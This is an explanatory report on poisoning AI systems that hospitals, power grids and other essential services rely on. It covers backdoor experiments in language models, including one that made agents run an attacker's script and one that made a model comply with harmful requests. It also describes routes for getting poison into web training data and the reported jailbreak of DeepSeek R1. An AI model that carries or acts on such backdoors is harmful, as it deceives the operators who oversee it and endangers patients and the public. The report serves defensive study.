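# Poisoning an AI system that society depends on: failure modes, reliance and reliability engineering

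## What it means to poison an AI system that a service depends on

Poisoning an AI system means deliberately corrupting the material used to build it, so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. That material is usually training data, and the attack is then called data poisoning. The danger to the public is greatest when an essential service relies on the model. Essential services are those whose loss quickly endangers health, safety or the economy, such as electricity, hospital care, communications and payments. A critical AI system is one whose failure would stop or corrupt such a service.

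As of early December 2026, no case of poisoning is publicly known to have disabled an essential service. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

### How a model learns, and where an attacker can intervene

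A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the function, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an early explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center, illustrates this with stop signs. The algorithm extracts patterns of colour and shape from hundreds or thousands of pictures, and the finished model searches new images for the same patterns. Nobody writes a rule for what a stop sign is, and the model learns only from the examples, so anyone who can alter them can change what it learns.

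Large language models, which generate text, are trained in several stages. Developers first train them on enormous text collections, mostly from the internet, then fine-tune them on much smaller sets of model answers, and finally adjust them using people's ratings of their output. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, finds that attackers could tamper with the data at each stage. Collection is the most exposed, because developers draw on sources they do not control. According to Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, fewer than 300 files are needed to mislead a language model. Fine-tuning sets are narrower, and so easier to influence. Cleaning the data can also help an attacker, since removing duplicates and smoothing out irregularities may remove signs of tampering.

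An attacker can also alter the model itself rather than its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this model poisoning. Many organisations download a model that somebody else trained and adapt it. The taxonomy cites research in which malicious behaviour planted in a model survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Buyers can do little to check for such behaviour, because nobody can read a file of weights as a programmer reads source code. Attackers can also poison a model through its updates. In federated learning, for instance, several hospitals might train a shared model without pooling their patient records, each sending only its proposed changes to a central server. One compromised participant can then send changes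 that corrupt the model for all of them.

Many systems also look things up while they are running. A hospital's AI assistant may fetch the current treatment guideline from a document store and base its answer on it, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can edit the store can change the answers without modifying the model.

These openings all lie in the AI supply chain, which is everything a deployed model is built from and runs on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by Australia's national science agency of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists data sources, labelling, weights, retrieved documents, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels among the parts of this chain. The operator of a power grid or a hospital controls only a few of these.

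### Poisoning, deception and ordinary hacking

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen, and they place poisoning in the training stage. An attacker can also deceive a model already in use by giving it a misleading input, which they call evasion. The standard example is tape on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car misread it. The model itself is intact, and the car can read the sign again once the tape is removed. Prompt injection is the equivalent for language models. The attacker inserts instructions into text that the model processes, such as an email or a web page.

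Sources differ on how to classify tampering with retrieved documents. Researchers call it "knowledge base poisoning", but the NIST taxonomy lists it under prompt injection because it happens during use, whereas Hershkovitz counts corrupted knowledge repositories as data poisoning. The practical difference for the people running a service is that they can delete a bad document in a minute, if they find it, but may have to retrain or replace a poisoned model.

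The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity. Ransomware that locks a hospital's servers is hacking, even if a model runs on them. Someone who breaks into the same servers to alter training records is both hacking and poisoning. Using AI as a tool for crime is not poisoning either. For example, Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, described a wave of cyberattacks on basic utilities in which AI helped the attackers.

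The most studied form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to an input or condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a category of their choosing. The resulting classifier assigned any picture with the patch to that category. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack normally requires access twice, once to corrupt the training and again to present the trigger. But the attacker doesn't need to present a trigger that will occur anyway. Hershkovitz gives the example of a pattern of radio interference that occurs only in wartime.

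### Four ways to fail

The NIST taxonomy divides poisoning by the attacker's aim, which is either to make a system unusable or to make it give the answers the attacker wants. For the people who depend on the service, it is more useful to divide poisoning by what they would see, and there are four main possibilities.

A poisoned system may stop running, usually because it performs so badly that its owners switch it off rather than because the software crashes. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers put spam containing long runs of ordinary words into the training data, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. An attacker may want the system switched off. The Belfer Center explainer describes a security alarm that reacts to stray cats until the guards turn it off, leaving the building open to a real intruder. A shutdown is disruptive, but everyone notices it immediately.

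A poisoned system that gives worse answers across the board keeps running. According to Vassilev and colleagues, operators can usually detect this by watching standard measures such as accuracy. But measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, which arrive the next day for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand but may take years for a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In the meantime, the result is a silent failure, in which the system produces output that is wrong but plausible.

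A backdoored system is wrong only when its input contains a planted trigger. Routine testing does little to reveal the backdoor, because the test examples don't contain the trigger and the model performs well on them. A related attack targets a group of people instead of inputs with a trigger. For example, the model might make errors for patients of a certain age or background while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

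Finally, a system may drift slowly, which is a particular risk for models that continue to learn in service. Some detectors that guard industrial plants against cyberattack retrain regularly on new sensor readings, because normal readings shift as machinery ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which an attacker feeds such a detector imitations of the signals that a corrupted sensor would send. No single reading need look alarming, but the detector comes to treat these signals as normal and then misses a later attack.

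### One fault in many places, and one fault that spreads

A failure can reach many people by two routes, which need different remedies. One is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a fault or a dependency. Suppose three hospitals buy the same triage model from one vendor, and the vendor sends out a poisoned update. All three start misjudging patients on the same morning, although no fault has spread from one hospital to another. A backup that runs the same model does not help, so engineers who design for redundancy care whether the spare shares anything with the original.

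Now suppose that a poisoned forecasting model underestimates the evening's demand for electricity. The grid operator schedules too little generation and a district loses power. Mobile phone masts there run down their batteries, and ambulance crews lose contact with their dispatchers. Only the forecasting model was faulty. The phone network and the ambulance service failed because something they relied on had failed first, which is called a cascading failure. Spare generating capacity or longer-lasting batteries would have interrupted it. Neither would have helped the three hospitals, which needed models of different origin or staff who could do triage without a model.

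AI makes the two harder to tell apart in advance. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and data can link organisations that look independent, and that maps of physical connections will not reveal those links. For example, a water company and a telephone company on opposite sides of a country may share no pipes or wires but still rely on the same model from the same supplier.

### A rough accounting of harm

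A simple product gives a first estimate of how much damage a failure does:

harm = people dependent × harm per person per hour × hours until someone finds the fault and restores the service

If only some of the system's answers are wrong, the product shrinks in proportion. The formula is crude, but an invented example shows how much its last term matters.

A group of hospitals uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous doses, at a steady 1,000 an hour around the clock. One afternoon the model stops for 3 hours, and 3,000 prescriptions go unchecked. In another year, a poisoned update causes the model to give a wrong answer on 1% of prescriptions, and nobody notices for nine months. In that time the model handles about 6.6 million prescriptions and gets about 65,700 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a missing one, the poisoned update does more damage than the outage after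 300 hours, or less than two weeks, and about 22 times as much over the nine months.

A wrong answer may not do the same harm as a missing one. When the model is down, pharmacists know it and can check the riskiest prescriptions by hand. A wrong answer of "safe" gives them no such warning, so it may well do more harm than no answer. Many of the errors might instead be false alarms that waste a few minutes each, and experienced staff would catch some of the rest. But the outage would be worse overall only if a wrong answer did less than about a twenty-second of the harm of a missing one. The formula also weights every hour equally. Services can often put off work for an hour but not for two days, so a long outage does more damage than its length suggests.

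Reliance can increase each term. More people depend on a system as more organisations adopt it. The harm per hour rises if the hospital has neglected its fallback, the person, procedure or simpler system that takes over when the main one fails. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, increases the number of hours because staff who trust the output do not look for a fault. Reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping systems working or making them fail safely, aims to reduce the same terms. For example, releasing an update to one hospital before the rest limits how many patients a bad update can reach.

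### Why accidents are evidence about attacks

Few real poisoning attacks have been documented. Vassilev and colleagues list three. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day, and Microsoft withdrew it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that pools information about malicious software, somebody submitted altered samples of a family of ransomware so that the service would misclassify it. All three systems were learning continuously from material that outsiders could supply, and none was an essential service. Hershkovitz adds the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed manipulated content in several language editions of Wikipedia, from which it may enter training data. In the same memorandum, Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical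 vulnerability" but describes attacks on the training stages of deployed language models as "largely theoretical", and the passages on power grids and hospitals concern what could happen.

Experiments can fill part of the gap by showing what a poisoned model does, but they show much less about what happens next in a control room or on a ward. The best evidence for that comes from accidents, because the service fails in the same way whatever the motive. If a dispatcher's screen goes blank, the ambulances are delayed equally whether the cause was sabotage or a typing error, and how soon they move again depends on whether anyone kept a paper map. Research on attacks seldom covers such accidents. The NIST taxonomy, for example, expressly excludes failures that arise from design or implementation flaws without an adversary.

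Accidents are a weaker guide to attacks in two respects. First, accidents happen at arbitrary times, while an attacker can choose the moment. Hershkovitz warns that a trigger could fire in a crisis, when reliance on the system is highest, so the harm from an outage on a quiet weekday may understate what the same fault could do in a heatwave or a war. Second, we can't estimate how often attacks will happen from the frequency of accidents.

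The other difference is that an attacker hides the cause. After an accident, the supplier normally wants to find the fault and reports it once found, and going back to the previous version often fixes the problem. After a poisoning, the previous version may be poisoned too. Hershkovitz notes that errors from a poisoned grid forecast would look like ordinary model drift, which delays the search for anything worse. Repair times taken from accidents are therefore likely to be too short for attacks. For the same reason, the absence of known cases is only limited evidence that none have occurred, since a hospital or utility might have recorded a slow or dormant poisoning as a model getting worse with age.

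## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiment up to that time on how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a language model. They found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a small model and also in one more than twenty times its size. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and it is still uncertain whether so few documents could plant anything worse.

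### The experiment

The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of a word), a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion.

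The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then a long run of random tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. To test whether clean text weakens the attack, the researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

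They measured gibberish by its perplexity, a standard gauge of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token, given the text before it. If every token is as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely ones, the perplexity is 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had noticeably degraded by that point.

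The attack needed more than 100 documents at every model size, and 250 were enough for all of them. The last column below gives approximate figures from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
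| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, yet the smallest model showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents this difference disappeared, and all four model sizes finished with a rise of roughly 355 to 460.

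### Why the count matters more than the share

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger dataset draws on more sources that an attacker could reach, while the number of documents the attacker needs hardly changes. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents for every larger model, so scale seemed to offer some protection.

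They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. Clean text almost never contains it, so training on more clean text does little to teach the model a different response.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on and very little on how much clean text came between them. Packing many poisoned examples into one training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes several separate updates. The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. The language switch needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether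 the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The same was true of a more dangerous backdoor, which made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

But the rule does not cover every kind of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied corruption without a trigger, which makes a model worse at everything. They measured how much the perplexity of clean text rose as the corrupted share of the training data, ε, increased, and found approximately

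relative rise in perplexity = C × ε^a

where C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In this case the share does matter. Simple theory predicts a = 2, because the poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and near the best setting of the weights the loss grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry much of what a model learns. An attacker who wants general damage therefore has to corrupt far more data, and the result is also easier for an operator to notice.

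### What later training removes

Training on clean examples after pretraining, the first stage of training, may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought it close to zero.

The researchers also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This is encouraging, but the examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so precisely, although ordinary safety training does cover common kinds of harm.

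Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others found that a gibberish backdoor survived safety training, while backdoors that made models give forbidden answers mostly did not. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 fine-tuning examples of refusals produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it. A backdoor learned in pretraining rather than fine-tuning may behave differently.

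### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which made AI agents download and run a script from an attacker's address. They built the agents to carry out users' requests by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set. All later training, including fine-tuning, preference training and practice on command-line tasks, used clean data.

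The backdoor survived. One of the triggers was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would turn up in normal work at that company without the attacker doing anything. With this trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in a model with 4 billion weights, 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This gives higher rates than a single attempt would, but a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. A rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command.

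These results needed around 500,000 short poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, though only with the rare-string trigger. These held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. After all the later training, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, compared with 20% for the larger set. A similar amount of text had reliably produced gibberish, but here it rarely produced a harmful action. The experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour was harder to learn or the later training removed more of it. It also doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, because all three models trained on the same amount of text.

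Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment but less vulnerable in another. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used poison without a trigger to bias models towards one company in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. Before fine-tuning, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The largest model kept less than 15% of the bias, while the smallest kept about 40%. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a response to a rare trigger, but neither team tested this. It is also unknown how vulnerable the leading models now in use are. They are far larger than the 13-billion-weight model of 2025, which was larger than any model in these two studies.

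### Getting poison into the training data

Anthropic argues that the 250-document result helps attackers less than it might seem to, because attackers' main difficulty is getting any documents into a training set, rather than the number they need. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already described two ways to do this. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. One way to poison them is to buy listed domains that have expired and supply different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for $60. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 of the images made a model misclassify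 a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other route was through Wikipedia, where editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, however, and these were made by copying articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even after an editor had removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the domain method, and they warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied. Six adopted their proposed defence, a cryptographic fingerprint of each file that reveals any later change. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in random order or waiting long enough for editors to catch bad edits.

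Graf and colleagues examined a broader route, comments on ordinary websites. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead they inserted comments into copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for training language models, and followed them through a standard data-cleaning process. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

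0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and the documents in the 2025 experiment were many times longer, so 250 comments might not be enough.

### Whether filters catch it

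Developers discard most of what they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose training data was drawn from 252.6 billion web documents. Simple quality rules removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remainder by another 75%, which left 9.7 billion, or about 4%. An attacker therefore cannot expect every planted page to survive. The filters remove poorly written or repeated text, but poisoned pages need not be either.

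*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on the output of tools that opponents of AI already use against web crawlers. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of the code samples they checked, but 93.6% of its code passed a public filter, compared with 95.0% of real code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of its text passed, depending on the filter. Most of the rejected text failed because it was formatted like technical documentation, and none failed because it was false.

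Some of this material has already reached the places where developers get their data. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl and found 564 distinct documents from three such tools. They also searched more than 443 million documents in two portions of FineWeb, a training set built from Common Crawl, and found one page of planted nonsense, far short of 250. They did not train any models on the material, so its effect is unknown.

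Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. So the backdoor in the 2025 experiment would be easier to remove than fluent falsehoods such as medical misinformation.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) claims that planted text has already changed the behaviour of a widely used language model. It describes a short request that made DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, ignore its safeguards. The request mentioned Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher who keeps a public code repository of prompts for defeating the safeguards of more than 25 models. The report says the request worked without a live internet connection, concludes that DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository,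 and calls this a real-world case of data poisoning.

The evidence is thin. The report infers the cause from the model's replies, without examining its training data. It describes no test of a similar request naming an invented person, which might have worked just as well if the model's safeguards were simply weak. One of its authors owns the repository, and the report appeared on the website of 0DIN, a company that sells AI security services.

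At about the same time, The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar incident in which Pliny made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene lyrics. In this case, Pliny said that the model's search tool had fetched instructions planted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified this as indirect prompt injection, but said it would become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repository. DeepSeek may well have collected the repository along with other public code, but nobody has shown that it caused R1's behaviour.

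### If a service relied on the poisoned model

In an essential service, the gibberish backdoor would cause an obvious failure, but only when the trigger appeared. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise referral letters, and one letter contains the trigger. The summary would be nonsense, so a doctor would notice immediately and read the letter instead. If the hospital no longer had enough staff to read its letters, an attacker could stop it from processing referrals by sending many letters that contain the trigger. An agent that runs a hidden command might give no visible sign.

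Poisoning could also lead to a common-cause failure, because models from unrelated companies may have trained on the same poisoned pages. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl provides 97% of the documents in one large open training collection and all of those in two others. Switching to another supplier may therefore not prevent the failure.

A staged rollout, which starts with a few sites, would probably miss the backdoor, as routine testing does. Searching the finished model for a backdoor is possible but difficult. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do by isolating it from other systems, giving it as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to approve risky commands. A hospital or grid operator can impose these limits without knowing whether the model is poisoned or having access to its supplier's training data.

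## A medical language model trained on false text, and the doctors who consult it

The backdoors in the 250-document experiment produced gibberish, which any reader would notice. Earlier in 2025, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, reported an experiment with fluent medical falsehoods. When false text made up 0.001% of the training data, a model gave more harmful answers, and standard medical tests did not reveal the damage. Whether such answers would hurt patients depends on how doctors respond to them, and several experiments have found that doctors often accept wrong advice from AI.

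### Planting false medical text

Alber and colleagues, a team at New York University, used The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They picked 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics. Most are in papers and abstracts from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, but many are in Common Crawl, a web archive that anyone with a website can add to. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, describes how an attacker could hide a fake article on a web page as invisible text for a crawler to collect. One example from the team was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

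Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the 50,000 false articles, which averaged 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They simulated the attack by mixing these articles directly into the training data. They trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights on about 31 billion tokens each. One model was trained only on clean text. For the other six, false articles about ten topics in one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the text. These six models produced more harmful text about both the attacked topics and medical topics that the researchers had not targeted.

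The team had each model continue short openings, such as a disease name followed by "treatment" or "risks". Clinicians read hundreds of the resulting passages, from both poisoned and clean models, and judged which could harm a patient.

The team then looked for the smallest effective dose, using misinformation about vaccines. When this misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of answers contained false information, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. At 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion weights, over 7% of answers still did. That dose took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as reporting a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This must mean percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% would be too small to detect in a few hundred passages.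 The clean model's rate was therefore between 2% and 3%, and the poison roughly tripled it.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, would take 40,000 articles and still cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. Later work found that a fixed number of documents was enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger, whereas damage without a trigger did depend on the share. Falsehoods about one topic lie somewhere between these two cases, because the topic's name works a little like a trigger but is common in clean text.

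### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests. The tests included 1,273 questions in the style of US licensing exams, 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams and 500 about research abstracts.

All five tests are multiple-choice. The researchers counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the tests didn't measure what the model would write freely. A model could pick the right option and still write something dangerous in reply to an open question.

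The tests also cover too many topics to reveal damage to a few of them. The Indian set spans more than 2,000 topics. If its questions were spread evenly, only about 21 of the 4,183 would concern ten poisoned topics. A model that got all 21 wrong would lose half a percentage point. That is less than the standard error of the score, a measure of chance variation, which is 0.8 points for a model that answers about half the questions correctly.

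Han, Nebelung and colleagues had found the same problem in 2024, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, by editing a finished model instead of its training text. They altered 1.1% of the model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and it performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that buys a model because of its exam results could not use those results to detect either kind of tampering.

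Alber and colleagues tried three common ways to improve a model's answers. They instructed the poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. But the models had never been trained to follow instructions and use supplied documents, as assistants are, so the same measures might work better on a commercial product.

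### Checking answers against a database of medical facts

A check on the model's output worked better. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, such as which drug may treat which disease. The graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 statements, which software had compiled from PubMed. The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks the model's answer into short statements of the form "concept, relation, concept".
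2. A smaller language model finds the closest match for each part in the graph, so that "lung cancer" leads to "lung carcinoma".
3. If the graph does not contain the resulting statement, the check flags it as potentially harmful.

The check flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The second figure would be much lower in a hospital, because most of the test passages were harmful and most real answers are not. Combined with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, the two figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and that the check also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 answers are harmful, as in the model with 0.001% poison. The check would flag 64 of those and about 525 of the 930 harmless answers:

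64 ÷ (64 + 525) ≈ 0.11

Only about one warning in nine would be correct. Doctors would soon learn to dismiss them, and a hospital that blocked every flagged answer would lose more than half of the good answers.

Many of the false alarms probably come from true statements that the graph lacks. An early version of the check also matched "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to its opposite, and the researchers had to add a separate step to detect negation. The relations they list, such as "may treat" and "contraindication", leave out quantities, so the check might well pass the right drug at ten times the right dose. The check's main advantage is that the graph is independent of the model under test, so poison in the model's training data does not change the facts in the graph.

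### Other hospital systems

Evidence about other clinical AI is thinner. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested methods of finding backdoors in poisoned models, using a medical imaging benchmark and a non-medical one at three rates of poisoning. It also cites guidance from November 2025 in which a coalition of more than 400 American healthcare organisations named model poisoning as a threat that needs its own incident-response plans. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) simulated tampering with the medical text and images that a system retrieves before answering.

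Recent work on prescribing and general clinical assistants mostly argues that poisoning is possible. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk analysis, traces how corrupt fine-tuning data could make a hospital's language model give wrong diagnoses for particular inputs. The attacker would need an opening, such as access to the training data, a scheduled retraining or poor filtering. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) analysed online discussions, including some about an AI system in Utah that renews prescriptions. Participants worried that hostile prompts could override its safeguards, or that sponsors could bias the material a clinical assistant retrieves. These concerns are not evidence that an attack has occurred.

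An accidental failure gives a better idea of how long a hospital might overlook a bad model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had not recognised how badly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time, and an error rate is only visible across many patients.

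### How doctors respond to wrong advice

A hospital that lets a model advise its doctors is counting on them to reject its mistakes. The number that reach patients is roughly

errors reaching patients = wrong answers × share that doctors accept

Automation bias raises the last term. More than 80% of American doctors now use AI, and 17% use it for diagnosis, according to American Medical Association figures cited by Digital Health Insights (2026).

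*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

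The physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, however, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

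An earlier trial, led by Jabbour, did measure clinicians without AI. McKnight's Senior Living reports that their accuracy on three diagnoses was 73.0% unaided, 2.9 points higher with a normal model and 11.3 points lower with a deliberately biased one. Rohan Khera and co-authors warned in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, that time pressure in ordinary practice would probably make such errors worse.

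Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

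A model can also mislead its users by failing to warn them. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An attacker might therefore only need to suppress a screening system's warnings to make it fail.

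The AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than it would be in a hospital, in 30% of the test mammograms and half of the Pakistani cases. No patient's health was at stake either, so the experiments might exaggerate the harm. But frequent mistakes give doctors a reason to be suspicious, whereas they would already trust a poisoned model that is right 99 times in 100 by the time it failed.

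Doctors may not notice that an AI system is wrong even when they see how patients respond to treatment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a drug and those who would not. The physicians gave the drug and saw results that showed the classification was wrong, but they continued to trust it. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians did not notice that either.

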